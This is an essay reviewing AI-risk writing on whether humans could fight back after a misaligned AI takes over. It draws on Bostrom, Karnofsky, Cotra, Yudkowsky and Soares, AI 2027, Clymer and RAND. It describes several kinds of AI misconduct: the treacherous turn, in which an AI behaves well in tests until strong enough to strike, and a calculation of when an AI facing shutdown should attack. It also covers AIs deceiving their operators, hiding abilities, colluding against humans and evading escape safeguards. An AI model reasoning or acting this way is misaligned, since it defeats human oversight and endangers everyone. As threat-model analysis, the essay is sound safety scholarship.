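Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later turned to AI risk, compares a future under misaligned AI to the *Terminator* films "minus the time travel and the part where humans win". He wrote this in a 2022 essay for his blog, Cold Takes. Some writers on AI risk would leave out the war as well. They think an AI able to beat humanity would not leave anyone in a position to fight back, and the case for this rests on four premises:

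1. A capable AI does not fight openly until it expects to win. Bostrom argues this in *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*.
2. When it does fight, it outmatches people in speed, numbers and planning. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relevant chapter of their book "We'd Lose" and add to it in an online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*.
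3. After it wins, its industry grows while the survivors' shrinks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how such growth could happen in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026).
4. It does not tire of the war. An essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas, *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, argues that a digital mind gains a great deal from patience.

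If all four premises are true, the survivors will never again be as strong relative to the machines as they were on the day they lost. They might hide for years and carry out occasional sabotage. But a weak side usually fights on in the hope that something will change in its favour, such as an occupier losing the will to stay, and these premises rule out any such change.

### An AI that waits

In Bostrom's story, years of experience teach people that smarter machines are safer. Driverless cars crash less as they improve, and military robots hit fewer bystanders. A research group then tests a general AI in a sealed environment. Its behaviour becomes more reassuring as it gets smarter, so the group lets it out. But a hostile AI that understood its situation would also behave well in the tests, because it needs people's trust while it is weak. Once it was strong enough, it would strike "without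 warning or provocation". Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*.

The AI doesn't have to plan the betrayal from the start. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time it does this by giving helpful answers and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier, and it hides the idea until nobody can stop it.

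If an AI waits to attack until it judges its chance of winning to be at least 95%, and its judgment is accurate, people will win at most one in twenty of the wars it starts. Their courage and skill don't improve those odds, because the AI's estimate already accounts for them.

Skynet does the opposite. It goes to war when its operators try to switch it off, before it has an army or the factories to build one. This is less foolish than it looks, as a simple calculation shows. An AI that attacks now wins with probability *p*. If it waits, it wins later with probability *q*, but only if it is still free to act by then, which has probability *s*. Waiting is better when

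*s* × *q* > *p*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that waiting would raise an AI's chance of winning from 15% to 95% if it stayed free in the meantime. An AI that is 99% sure of staying free should wait, since its overall chance of winning would be about 94% (0.99 × 0.95). If its developers are about to replace it and its chance of staying free is only 10%, waiting gives it less than a 10% chance of winning. It then does better to attack at once, at 15%, although it will probably lose. Skynet's operators are trying to shut it down, so its chance of staying free is close to zero.

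The calculation assumes that the AI cares only about winning, but Bostrom gives a reason why even an AI facing shutdown might stay quiet. If it expects its developers to give the next system similar goals, it may accept being shut down, since the next system would pursue those goals anyway. An AI is therefore most likely to stay quiet if it has plenty of time or trusts its successors. An AI that expects a successor with different goals may have neither the time nor the trust.

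### Outmatched on paper and on the ground

A superintelligence outplans people by definition. The harder question is how quickly better plans become better weapons and factories. Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter discusses this question, along with how an AI could be a threat from inside a computer and how much the laws of physics would limit it. Their online supplement is worded more mildly than the chapter's title, and calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs "a dicey affair".

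Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler gives the stronger version of this argument in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his paraphrase of the book, a superintelligence that tries to kill us will succeed, so every safeguard has to work the first time. His own example of why there may be no second chance is an AI that spreads across the internet like a virus, so that nobody can unplug it. He adds that the next question is how much damage it could do from there. A review in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

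Much of this disagreement is about whether people would also have AI on their side. Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* that a well-known scenario of human extinction gives "AI superpowers" to only one side. He thinks an engineered plague would be far from certain to succeed if the defenders had similar tools. That is a good reply to the claim that people would die before they could react, but it doesn't show that they would win. Those who survived the first attack would still face an enemy that may control most of the world's factories.

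### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat everyone else through sheer numbers, without being superintelligent. He assumes only that each could do roughly what a person can do when working remotely from a computer.

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. If training uses *T* units of computation and one copy uses *c* units in a year, the computers that trained the AI can afterwards run *T*/*c* copies for a year. Karnofsky uses estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036, and gets several hundred million copies. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could research how to run more copies on each one.

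*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a similar starting point and a rate of growth. The number of AI chips that factories produce is doubling roughly every year, so a world that could run 270 million AIs in one year could run about 540 million the next. Five doublings would bring the total to 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive.

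With numbers like these, the fight looks more like a civil war than a sudden blow from a being nobody understands. Before it starts, AIs work throughout the economy and mostly behave themselves, for the same reason that people who hate their government mostly avoid uprisings that would fail. A few cause trouble, but nobody stops using AI. Then the AIs see an opportunity to act together. Karnofsky uses this comparison to answer people who expect plenty of warning. Revolutions have warning signs too, and they still turn from quiet to fighting very quickly.

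His AIs are also vulnerable because most of their computers are in a few places, and governments could destroy or shut down those computers if they realised what was happening. The AIs therefore need what he calls "headquarters", property where they can run safely and build up their strength. He suggests they might get it with the help of human allies, by deceiving the companies that run them, or through a deal with a government. Once a headquarters was strong enough, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today.

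In Karnofsky's version, people have a real chance to win, but it comes before the takeover. They would also be fighting other people, whom the AIs had recruited with money, threats or promises of good treatment afterwards. Survivors could not assume that everyone they met underground was on their side.

Karnofsky argues only that AIs could defeat humanity, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He doesn't discuss what survivors might do if the AIs had won but had not yet caught everybody. Greater numbers alone might not end resistance, because human armies have often outnumbered insurgents and failed to eliminate them. A hundred million AIs in a data centre also can't search a forest without drones, robots or human followers, and somebody has to build the drones.

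### What the machines still need people for

P. W. Singer (2009), in *Gaming the Robot Revolution*, made an early version of this objection. Singer, a scholar of military robotics, listed four conditions for a takeover like Skynet's:

- The machines have a survival instinct or a will to power.
- They are more intelligent than people but lack qualities such as empathy.
- They can fuel, repair and reproduce themselves without human help.
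- People have lost every means of overriding them.

His example for the third condition was the Global Hawk, a drone that could fly 3,000 miles and circle for 24 hours by itself but needed people on the ground to refuel and repair it.

Later arguments weaken most of this list. Bostrom's AI can seek power without caring whether it is destroyed, and Karnofsky's AIs don't have to be smarter than people. Singer himself allowed that a superintelligent machine might find a way around every barrier, including human overrides. He also thought *The Matrix* was a better guide than *The Terminator*, because people already depend on technology they don't understand. He asked why machines would plot to seize power from people who already couldn't do anything important without their help.

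The condition about fuel and repair has lasted best, although Cotra has changed what it is a condition for. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as AIs plus enough chips, power stations, factories and robots that, if every human suddenly died, they could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she points out that AIs must reach this stage before they kill the last person, or they will die out too. But she thinks they could plausibly rule the world while still relying on people for important physical work. So self-sufficiency is a condition for extinction, and a takeover might come without it. (A short-sighted machine could still ignore the condition, as the robots of *R.U.R.* do.)

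An AI that attacked before it was self-sufficient would damage things it needed. If most power-station workers were dead or in hiding, the electricity grid might fail within days. Trade would stop, cutting off the supply of spare parts. The claim that the machines' industry grows after the takeover would then be false, at least for a while. Suppose the two sides start with equal output, and the machines' output doubles every year while the survivors' halves. After three years the machines produce 64 times as much. But if the war has wrecked the machines' supply chains and their output also halves each year, the two sides are still equal after three years, although both are much poorer.

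Defenders of the no-war argument reply to this with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth drops dead, leaving a single AI as clever as a brilliant human scientist. The AI controls two robots and runs on one chip connected to a solar panel, so the failure of the grid doesn't affect it. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips may last for decades if the AI looks after them. The robots can repair each other, and each time they scavenge another chip and panel, they can run another AI. Over a long time, the AIs and robots could rebuild a chip industry using simpler and slower machines than ours.

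This scenario seems possible, but it works partly because everyone is already dead. If several million people were alive, an AI on a rooftop with two robots would have to survive being found by people who were also looking for solar panels. A large AI could have many such outposts and might guard them well, but Reese's soldiers could still hurt this kind of enemy.

### How soon AI could do without people

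Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AIs clearly did not yet have the abilities they would need to survive alone. She thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She kept to the ten-year forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee published later that year. Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

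Lee bases his doubts on machines he has reported on. He once thought small delivery robots would soon appear everywhere, but six years later they had not. Humanoid robots still handle objects much worse than people do, and a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't worth having. He also points to the knowledge that workers carry in their heads. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories.

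Cotra replies that companies have a strong motive to train AIs in those skills, because chip production is already a bottleneck. An AI that learned quickly could also do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error. As an alternative to robots, she suggests that superintelligent AIs might direct laboratory research that produced tiny self-copying machines, somewhat like bacteria. Lee accepts that enough clever AIs would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades.

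Cotra and Lee agree that today's AIs still need a great many people. Cotra guesses that sustaining them takes tens of millions, and she wants someone to measure this number and track it as it falls. Once it reaches thousands or hundreds, the AIs could get by with a small group they had coerced or won over. Lee thinks the number will stay high because the jobs are scattered. If a part breaks at a mine in Chile, for example, someone has to be there to fix it.

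The number also matters for resistance. While it is in the tens of millions, workers could do more harm to a ruling AI by stopping work than most armies could with rifles. Lee describes a society in which AIs make all the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out, and he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. But an AI that instructs workers through earpieces can also notice when they stop, and it could threaten their families or food. Workers who were hard to replace might be able to bargain, but only until a robot could do their job.

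Robots would also take time to build. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If useful robots caused a huge rise in demand at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The tightest constraint is reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Replacing 20 million workers one for one would take nearly seven years at 3 million robots a year, or two years at 10 million.

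The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects a much faster change. In Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him, superintelligent AIs create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories. Denain and Rivière's evidence supports part of this, since American companies can refit a whole car plant in 6 to 10 months. But Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots building other robots. Their figures describe how fast human industry could move with unlimited money, and a superintelligence might do better. The two forecasts differ on how much better, and nobody has evidence about that yet.

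Drones would multiply sooner than humanoid robots. Factories made about 16 million drones in 2025, and Denain and Rivière think 100 to 200 million a year is achievable by the end of 2030. An AI could therefore have enough machines to hunt people before it had enough to replace them. A careful AI would leave most of its human workers alive and use the drones to keep them obedient.

In another 2026 essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a much later stage, *AI production supremacy*, when removing people from the industries that make and run AI would raise output. She compares this to chess, where a human partner now only gets in a computer's way. She thinks people would by then be worse than useless at any physical task with a measurable result, including "blowing something up". Every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AIs could trivially take over if they wanted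 to.

At that stage, an armed resistance would have very little to work with. The chess comparison shows that an AI would be a better saboteur than a person, but a person might still be able to sabotage something. The survivors would face guards, alarms and repair crews that outmatched them, and any damage they did might not last a day.

### Rival AIs and attacks that come too soon

Several powerful AIs might prevent any one of them from taking over. Karnofsky thinks this is a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about AI, but that it fails if the AIs have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate with one another. The contest would then be between the combined strength of the AIs and that of people. So the objection depends on whether AIs with different aims could trust each other enough to share a victory. Each might fear betrayal, and attacking a rival could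 look safer than making a treaty with it.

If the AIs couldn't cooperate, people would not necessarily be better off. In a reply to Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, says he thinks war between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI with no rivals could go slowly and leave people somewhere to live, which Christiano thinks would take a tiny fraction of its resources. An AI at war with an equal might take land and materials that people need, because getting ahead by a couple of days could decide how much of the world it ends up with. In fiction, rebels usually gain an ally when the machines are divided, but in the war Christiano describes they would more likely be in the way.

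Soares doesn't expect "drawn-out resource fights", because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly enough to keep them short. He also argues that this AI would not leave survivors alone, because people who have built one superintelligence might build another. Killing them seems easier to him than watching them forever.

Christiano disagrees about the resources needed to keep humanity from interfering. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources and have less than a one in a billion chance of being seriously inconvenienced by humanity. Another commenter in the discussion adds that such an AI could easily maintain several superintelligent police for every human. Soares and Christiano therefore disagree strongly about whether people would live, but neither expects them to be able to fight. If Christiano is right, resistance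 would be hopeless, so the AI would have no need to kill people and many might survive.

Weaker AIs, by contrast, may attack before they are ready. The calculation about waiting shows how even an intelligent AI could do this. An AI that expects its developers to retrain it, or a rival to overtake it, might accept poor odds. It might also misjudge them. Cotra expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few people still working can be replaced. The AIs might not be sure either, and one that guessed wrong would win its war and then be unable to keep the electricity running.

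People would have their best chance against an attack like this, but Christiano thinks weak AIs may kill a great many people during a takeover, because they have to carry out threats or can't find a gentler way to make people harmless. Even after such an attack was defeated, developers would still have to work out how to build an AI that wouldn't try to attack, although they would presumably find it easier to get support for the work.

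### Which takeovers would leave a long fight

| The AI when it takes over | What survivors could use against it | The fight that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient, far ahead of people, with no rivals | Almost nothing | Little or none, and people live only if the AI allows it |
| In control, but dependent on human workers | Their labour | Possibly years of strikes and sabotage under close watch |
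| Victorious, but unable to maintain its own industry | Its shortages and breakdowns | Possibly a long war that people could win |
| One of several rivals, none of them dominant | The AIs' need for allies | Possibly long, but fought mostly between AIs |

The no-war argument is strong for the first kind of AI in the table and weaker for each one after it. It could fail for the other three because at least one of its premises is false in each case. An AI that needs human workers has to keep some of them alive, and one that can't make spare parts will see its industry shrink. An AI with rivals has to compete with them as well as with the survivors.

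These exceptions offer little hope to the survivors of a *decisive* takeover. If people could drive out an AI whose industry was collapsing, it had not seized power decisively. An AI that depends on human workers is the clearest case of one that might hold effectively all power and still face years of resistance, but its dependence would probably be temporary, because it could spend those years building robots. The workers would have to realize that their time was limited and win before the robots could replace them.

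Timing therefore matters more than how well people fight. An AI that attacked in 2026 would need tens of millions of people afterwards, by Cotra's guess, while one that had already reached production supremacy would need nobody. Under Bostrom's argument, a clever AI has a reason to wait until then, but fear of rivals or replacement gives it a reason to attack earlier. Whether there would be a war to fight depends largely on which reason is stronger.

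## Written forecasts and what they place after the takeover

Several people who worry about AI have written scenarios, often month by month, of how a machine might defeat humanity. These have invented companies and characters, and parts of them read like thrillers, but the writers want readers to ask whether the events could really happen. The scenarios are a different kind of evidence from films because a forecaster can let everybody die if that seems the most likely outcome, while a film's plot or its sequels may need survivors.

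### How the authors made them

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) offer their scenario as a best guess and give "predictive accuracy" as their goal. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players role-play a crisis, and on feedback from more than 100 people. They say they weren't aiming at any particular ending the first time, and they reached the "race" ending, in which humanity dies. They then wrote a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same start.

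*AI 2027* becomes less confident as its story goes on. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in computing power and test scores. Once the AIs are smarter than people, it compares forecasting to guessing the chess moves of a much stronger player. Everything after the takeover belongs to this least certain part.

Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote the story "How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years" (2025). The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Blueprint for AI Armageddon* includes the whole story and an interview with him. He calls the story "my worst nightmare" and says it isn't a prediction. But he also puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 40%, and says that if AI advances very quickly and does take over, this is roughly how he imagines it. So the story is a conditional forecast. Its dates are already wrong, since the machine's attack begins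 in the middle of 2026.

Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write that the scenario in Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about an AI called Sable, "isn't a prediction". The disclaimer is in *Resources for Part II*, a page of the book's online supplement.

The most recent example is Ben Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for Marine Corps University. Zweibelson, a combat veteran who directs a strategy group at US Space Command, opens and closes it with invented histories that run to 2030. He uses them to argue that officers need a new theory of war, and he gives no probability for either history.

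| Scenario | Who is alive after the AI gains control | Do they fight, and for how long? |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Nearly everyone until mid-2030, then nobody | No |
| Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Nobody in the end | The contest comes earlier, between the AI and its developer's safeguards |
| Clymer's story | About 3% of humanity, later kept under glass domes | Governments fight for about half a year, but the survivors don't |
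| Zweibelson, opening scenario | Everyone at first | No, because the AIs destroy each other within hours |
| Zweibelson, closing scenario | Most people, when the story stops | The story stops too early to tell |

### Living under the winner

In *AI 2027*, a company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best AI is working against it, and a committee votes six to four to keep using it. That AI secretly designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own aims. Agent-5 is soon advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals. Kokotajlo and colleagues call December 2027 "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future.

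People then live for about two and a half years under AIs they can't remove. Agent-5 and its Chinese rival secretly agree to support each other against humans. In 2029 they persuade both governments to replace them with a joint system, Consensus-1, whose supposed goal is for everyone to flourish. Doctors can cure most diseases, poverty ends, and people without work receive a luxurious income. Political leaders stay in office, mostly for show. Everyone knows the machines would win if they attacked, but trust grows as weeks pass without an attack.

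*AI 2027* uses the chapter title "Takeover" only at 2030, when the killing starts. By the definition used here, the decisive takeover came at least several months earlier, when no human group could any longer block or dislodge the AIs. After that point, billions of people are still alive, well fed and free to meet. They have nearly everything that Reese's soldiers lacked, but they don't resist, because hardly anyone thinks there is an enemy. The few who object can enjoy the entertainment like everyone else or "post angry screeds into the void".

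Consensus-1 waits because delay makes its victory more certain. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way of its factories and kills most of them within hours with an engineered disease. The forecast covers the survivors in one clause, in which drones kill the "preppers in bunkers, sailors on submarines".

Those are the main characters of the *Terminator* series, from Reese in his shelter to the commanders aboard their submarine in *Terminator Salvation*. The six films follow people whom *AI 2027* covers in about fifteen words. The films never explain where Skynet gets its first factories. By contrast, Consensus-1 inherits an economy that was already making a million robots a month in 2028 and had spread over large parts of the ocean by 2030, so a submarine would have few safe places to surface.

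The clause doesn't mention how long the hunt takes. A submarine can hide for weeks or months and a well-stocked bunker perhaps for years, so the last sailor might outlive most of humanity by some time, though without resisting. Still, the brevity is odd, because Kokotajlo and colleagues care about detail and say the project would have lost much of its value if they had simply claimed that a clever AI would find some way to win. They describe in great detail how the AI gains power, but barely describe the bunkers. Tabletop exercises may not help much here, since the players would have no moves left.

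The book's suspense also comes early. Yudkowsky and Soares made Sable's developer, Galvanic, fairly careful in order "to provide a challenge to Sable", according to the book's website. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version, quotes the book on some of Sable's moves. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved maths problem, but doesn't because a proof would attract attention. Galvanic has validated half a dozen tricks for stopping its AIs from escaping, but the one that should raise the alarm fails because Sable has begun to think in a new way, so Galvanic's staff miss their chance to stop it. A pandemic comes later, in several waves, and readers already know the ending from the title of Part II, "One Extinction Scenario".

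### Governments that fight and survivors who don't

Only Clymer describes a real war between people and a machine. His AI, U3, forges intelligence to start a war between the United States and China, then releases engineered plagues. When a fifth of humanity is dead, it offers vaccines and resistant crops to any government that surrenders. Russia accepts, but the United States and China refuse and fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities. Analysts in makeshift shelters search satellite images for U3's hidden bases and bombard the ones they find.

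In this war U3 fights like an insurgent. It has bases on every major continent, keeps them moving, sets up decoy camps, and waits for the governments to run out of missiles. The governments have far more firepower at first, but they can't find their targets or repair their equipment, while U3's factories grow. By January 2027 only 3% of people, roughly 250 million, are alive, and the armies are gone.

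Even 250 million people would give a resistance an enormous pool of recruits. But the survivors are hungry, live alone or in small groups, and can't safely breathe the air outside. U3's soldiers are human, and it has recruited many of its followers through criminal gangs and cults. The soldiers drive through empty towns, pull survivors out of attics and take them away in trucks, and nobody in the story shoots at them.

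In Clymer's story, U3 still needs human workers, and robots don't outnumber them until 2031. That dependence could give survivors some leverage. But cameras and microphones cover the workers, and anyone who whispers about rebellion is gone the next morning. This might well be enough to prevent a revolt, although U3 would have to keep it up for about four years in bases all over the world. Clymer also mentions rival AIs, some loyal to their makers, that warn people about U3 early on. They play no part in the war, though in fiction such allies often save the rebels.

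U3 spares the last people because it has "a grain of morality" left, and it builds glass domes where they can garden and dance. Some of them lie awake going over the days before the defeat, looking for a strategy that might have worked.

Zweibelson doubts that a resistance would understand what was happening to it. He expects a resistance like the one in *The Terminator*, where pockets of people fight AI regimes, to lose, probably without noticing. In what he calls "phantasmal war", an AI attacks people's shared sense of what is real. If soldiers no longer see a reason to leave their barracks, the AI doesn't need to defeat them in the field.

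In Zweibelson's closing scenario, China is about to invade Taiwan, and almost overnight 80% of Taiwanese people stop wanting to resist. Most of those who still do either avoid certain social media or have little access to computers because of age, disability or poverty. An organiser would have to start with them. Months later, the United States and its NATO allies switch on a worldwide AI defence system. The scenario ends a week after that, when the system locks its operators out, which is about where a post-defeat film would begin.

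The change of heart in Taiwan is the weakest step, because he gives no mechanism for it. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately avoided such a step. They aren't sure that even a superintelligence could talk an ordinary person into anything, so their Agent-5 wins through extremely skilled office politics and lobbying. This requires a much less remarkable ability and still leaves people unwilling to resist.

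### When the machines destroy each other

In Zweibelson's opening scenario, the United States and China each build an AI far beyond human ability. On 27 May 2030 the American AI takes full control of national defence, and within 12 hours the Chinese one decides it must attack. The two AIs destroy each other within hours, along with almost all advanced technology. They can't harm people directly, but humanity falls back "into the seventeenth century overnight", and neither country is sure who won.

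People then have the planet to themselves again without having fought for it, much as they do when bacteria kill Wells's Martians. Zweibelson doesn't say what happens next, but a return to seventeenth-century conditions would be deadlier than it may sound. About half a billion people were alive in 1650, and more than eight billion are now. If farms without tractors or factory-made fertiliser could feed only half a billion, more than nine in ten people would die. The toll would probably be lower, since people would still know about germs and modern crops, but the famine could easily be the worst in history.

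The scenario also needs the two AIs to be very evenly matched. If either kept a few working data centres and power stations, it would face a human race without electricity, and the outcome would be a decisive takeover instead.

### Buterin's doubts about a clean victory

The clause about bunkers makes sense only if the first attack leaves very few people alive. Vitalik Buterin argues in his reply to *AI 2027* that a clean victory like this is unlikely if defences also advance. He notes that the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet people are no better protected against disease.

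Buterin guesses that better air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate detection and quarantine by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would leave each patient infecting one person at most, and outbreaks would die out. A disease designed by a superintelligence might be harder to stop, and he admits that an all-out attack would still be extremely dangerous.

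His argument rests on three preconditions:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1.
2. Consensus-1 can't hack everyone's defences and switch them off at once.
3. Consensus-1 doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

He thinks the first could go either way, depending on choices governments make in the next few years. He is more hopeful than most security experts about the second, because developers with good AI could find the bugs in their software before releasing it. For the third, he wants people, especially officials, to have their own AIs that check what more powerful AIs tell them.

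In the race ending, the first and third have failed by 2030. Consensus-1 runs on the computers of both superpowers and has captured governments and the media. Clymer's story also casts doubt on the idea of loyal AI advisers. A rival AI warns officials about U3, but they ignore it because the rival's makers would benefit if the leading company slowed down. So Buterin and Kokotajlo's team mainly disagree about whether anyone could keep defences outside the leading AI's control in the years before the attack.

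If people did keep them, Buterin thinks a high chance that the attack would partly fail could be enough to deter it. A simple calculation shows why this might work on an AI that already has a great deal to lose. Let *G* be what it gains from a successful attack, *L* what it loses from a failed one, and *f* the chance of failure. Attacking is worthwhile only if

(1 − *f*) × *G* > *f* × *L*, or in other words *f* < *G*/(*G* + *L*)

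Suppose, with invented numbers, that the remaining human land is worth 1 to the AI and that it would lose 50 if an attack failed. It should then attack only if the chance of failure is below about 2%. Consensus-1, which delays its attack to be surer of winning, is the kind of AI that would care about a 2% risk. The argument is weaker if leaving people alone is also dangerous, for example because they might build a rival superintelligence. Removing them would then be worth much more than their land.

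Filters, sensors and trustworthy software are defences for people who still have governments, factories and electricity. Survivors of a defeat would have trouble making them. If Buterin is right, an attack would leave far more people alive than in *AI 2027*, and many of them would still have working states, so they wouldn't yet have lost the war. His reply is not evidence that an insurgency could succeed after a decisive takeover, and he doesn't claim that it is.

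### Forecasts that are also stories

The forecasters are fairly open about telling stories. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* "in an engaging style", and his co-authors joke that he wrote the fun parts and they wrote the boring ones. Clymer says people don't really believe something could happen until they can picture it. Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose their setup because it was "plausible and easy to write".

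In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they also made the story unusually slow and comprehensible. Real history can jump, as it did for people who woke up to news of the atomic bomb in August 1945, but a story that jumped like that would have felt less plausible. The pace of the Sable story is therefore not their forecast. If anything, they think the end could come faster. The video version had to fit into 40 minutes, so its makers simplified the pandemic as well.

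Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that a chain of plausible choices soon becomes very unlikely as a whole, an objection Yudkowsky once raised against films. They answer that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, if many paths lead to the same place. One story can't show that the paths converge, and in *Why did you pick this setup?* they accept that the case has to rest on the arguments in Part I of the book. They invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which things go well, and predict that its AI will be unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. A story about a successful resistance would probably have an unrealistically weak AI, because the rebels need a weak point to attack.

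In *The end of the world isn't as likely as humans fighting back*, the futurist Jamais Cascio argues that apocalyptic forecasts in general make exciting reading but describe the least likely futures and don't help create a better one. Bostrom considers sudden extinction a dull ending that storytellers avoid, while Cascio finds the end of the world dramatic. The difference may depend on the purpose of the story, since sudden extinction can work quite well as a warning even if it makes a poor film.

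Most of these scenarios are warnings. Clymer says he is telling his story because "the future is not set yet", almost the same words John Connor sends his mother. In his Astral Codex Ten review of the book, Alexander writes that Soares's institute, MIRI, thinks the public might be ready to "rise up against AI" if someone put the case clearly. MIRI hopes for that uprising before anyone builds the machine. A writer with that aim has little reason to work out what people in a bunker could do ten years after a takeover, and a hopeful last chapter might even weaken the warning.

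For this reason, the absence of insurgencies from these scenarios is only weak evidence that survivors couldn't fight. The scenarios also aren't independent. Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, used to work at MIRI, and Zweibelson relies heavily on Bostrom and on Yudkowsky and Soares. Nobody in this group seems to have run an exercise that begins the day after the defeat, with players taking the roles of people in bunkers and on submarines.

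## Estimates of who would survive

A few researchers have estimated how many people would survive an AI attack or takeover. Their figures are the closest thing to data on the aftermath of a human defeat, but they rest on judgement and simple arithmetic.

The best-known numbers in the AI debate don't measure how many people would survive. Many people in the field have a "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing a disaster. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the figure is 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% for Elon Musk, 10 to 20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and 10 to 25% for Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. But some people use "doom" to mean extinction, and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, which nearly everyone might survive.

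These figures also combine the chance of a takeover with the chance that it kills everyone. Two people with a p(doom) of 20% can therefore disagree sharply about whether a takeover would leave survivors. One might think that a takeover has a 20% chance of happening and would certainly kill everyone, while the other might think that it has an 80% chance of happening and a 25% chance of killing everyone if it does.

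In *Extinction of the human species*, Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge reviews the academic literature on how humanity might die out. He concludes that every route to extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened, so any estimate is deeply uncertain.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American think tank RAND, doubted that AI could cause human extinction and proposed a project to find out. He, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Their hypothesis, Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they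 didn't count the collapse of society as extinction.

One convincing scenario would be enough to refute this hypothesis, but a few unconvincing ones can't prove it. The team looked at three threats.

Nuclear war was the least likely of the three to kill everyone. Vermeer thinks some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all the warheads that nine countries own, which number more than 12,000. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. So Cameron was probably right to assume some people would live through Skynet's first attack.

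The team was less sure about engineered disease. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report on extinction by this route: "we cannot rule out the possibility". The main obstacle for the AI is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and it would then have to reach each of them.

The third threat was deliberate heating of the planet. Vermeer thinks ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon call this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but add that it is unclear how AI would help bring it about.

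They also concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes:

- the objective of killing everyone
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

An AI that lacked any one of these would fail, according to the team. The fourth is close to what Cotra calls self-sufficiency. Without it, the AI would probably shut down before it could go after communities that had isolated themselves. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

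### Counting the people who are left

Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Each nine added to the death rate divides the number of survivors by ten.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors, from 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
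| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
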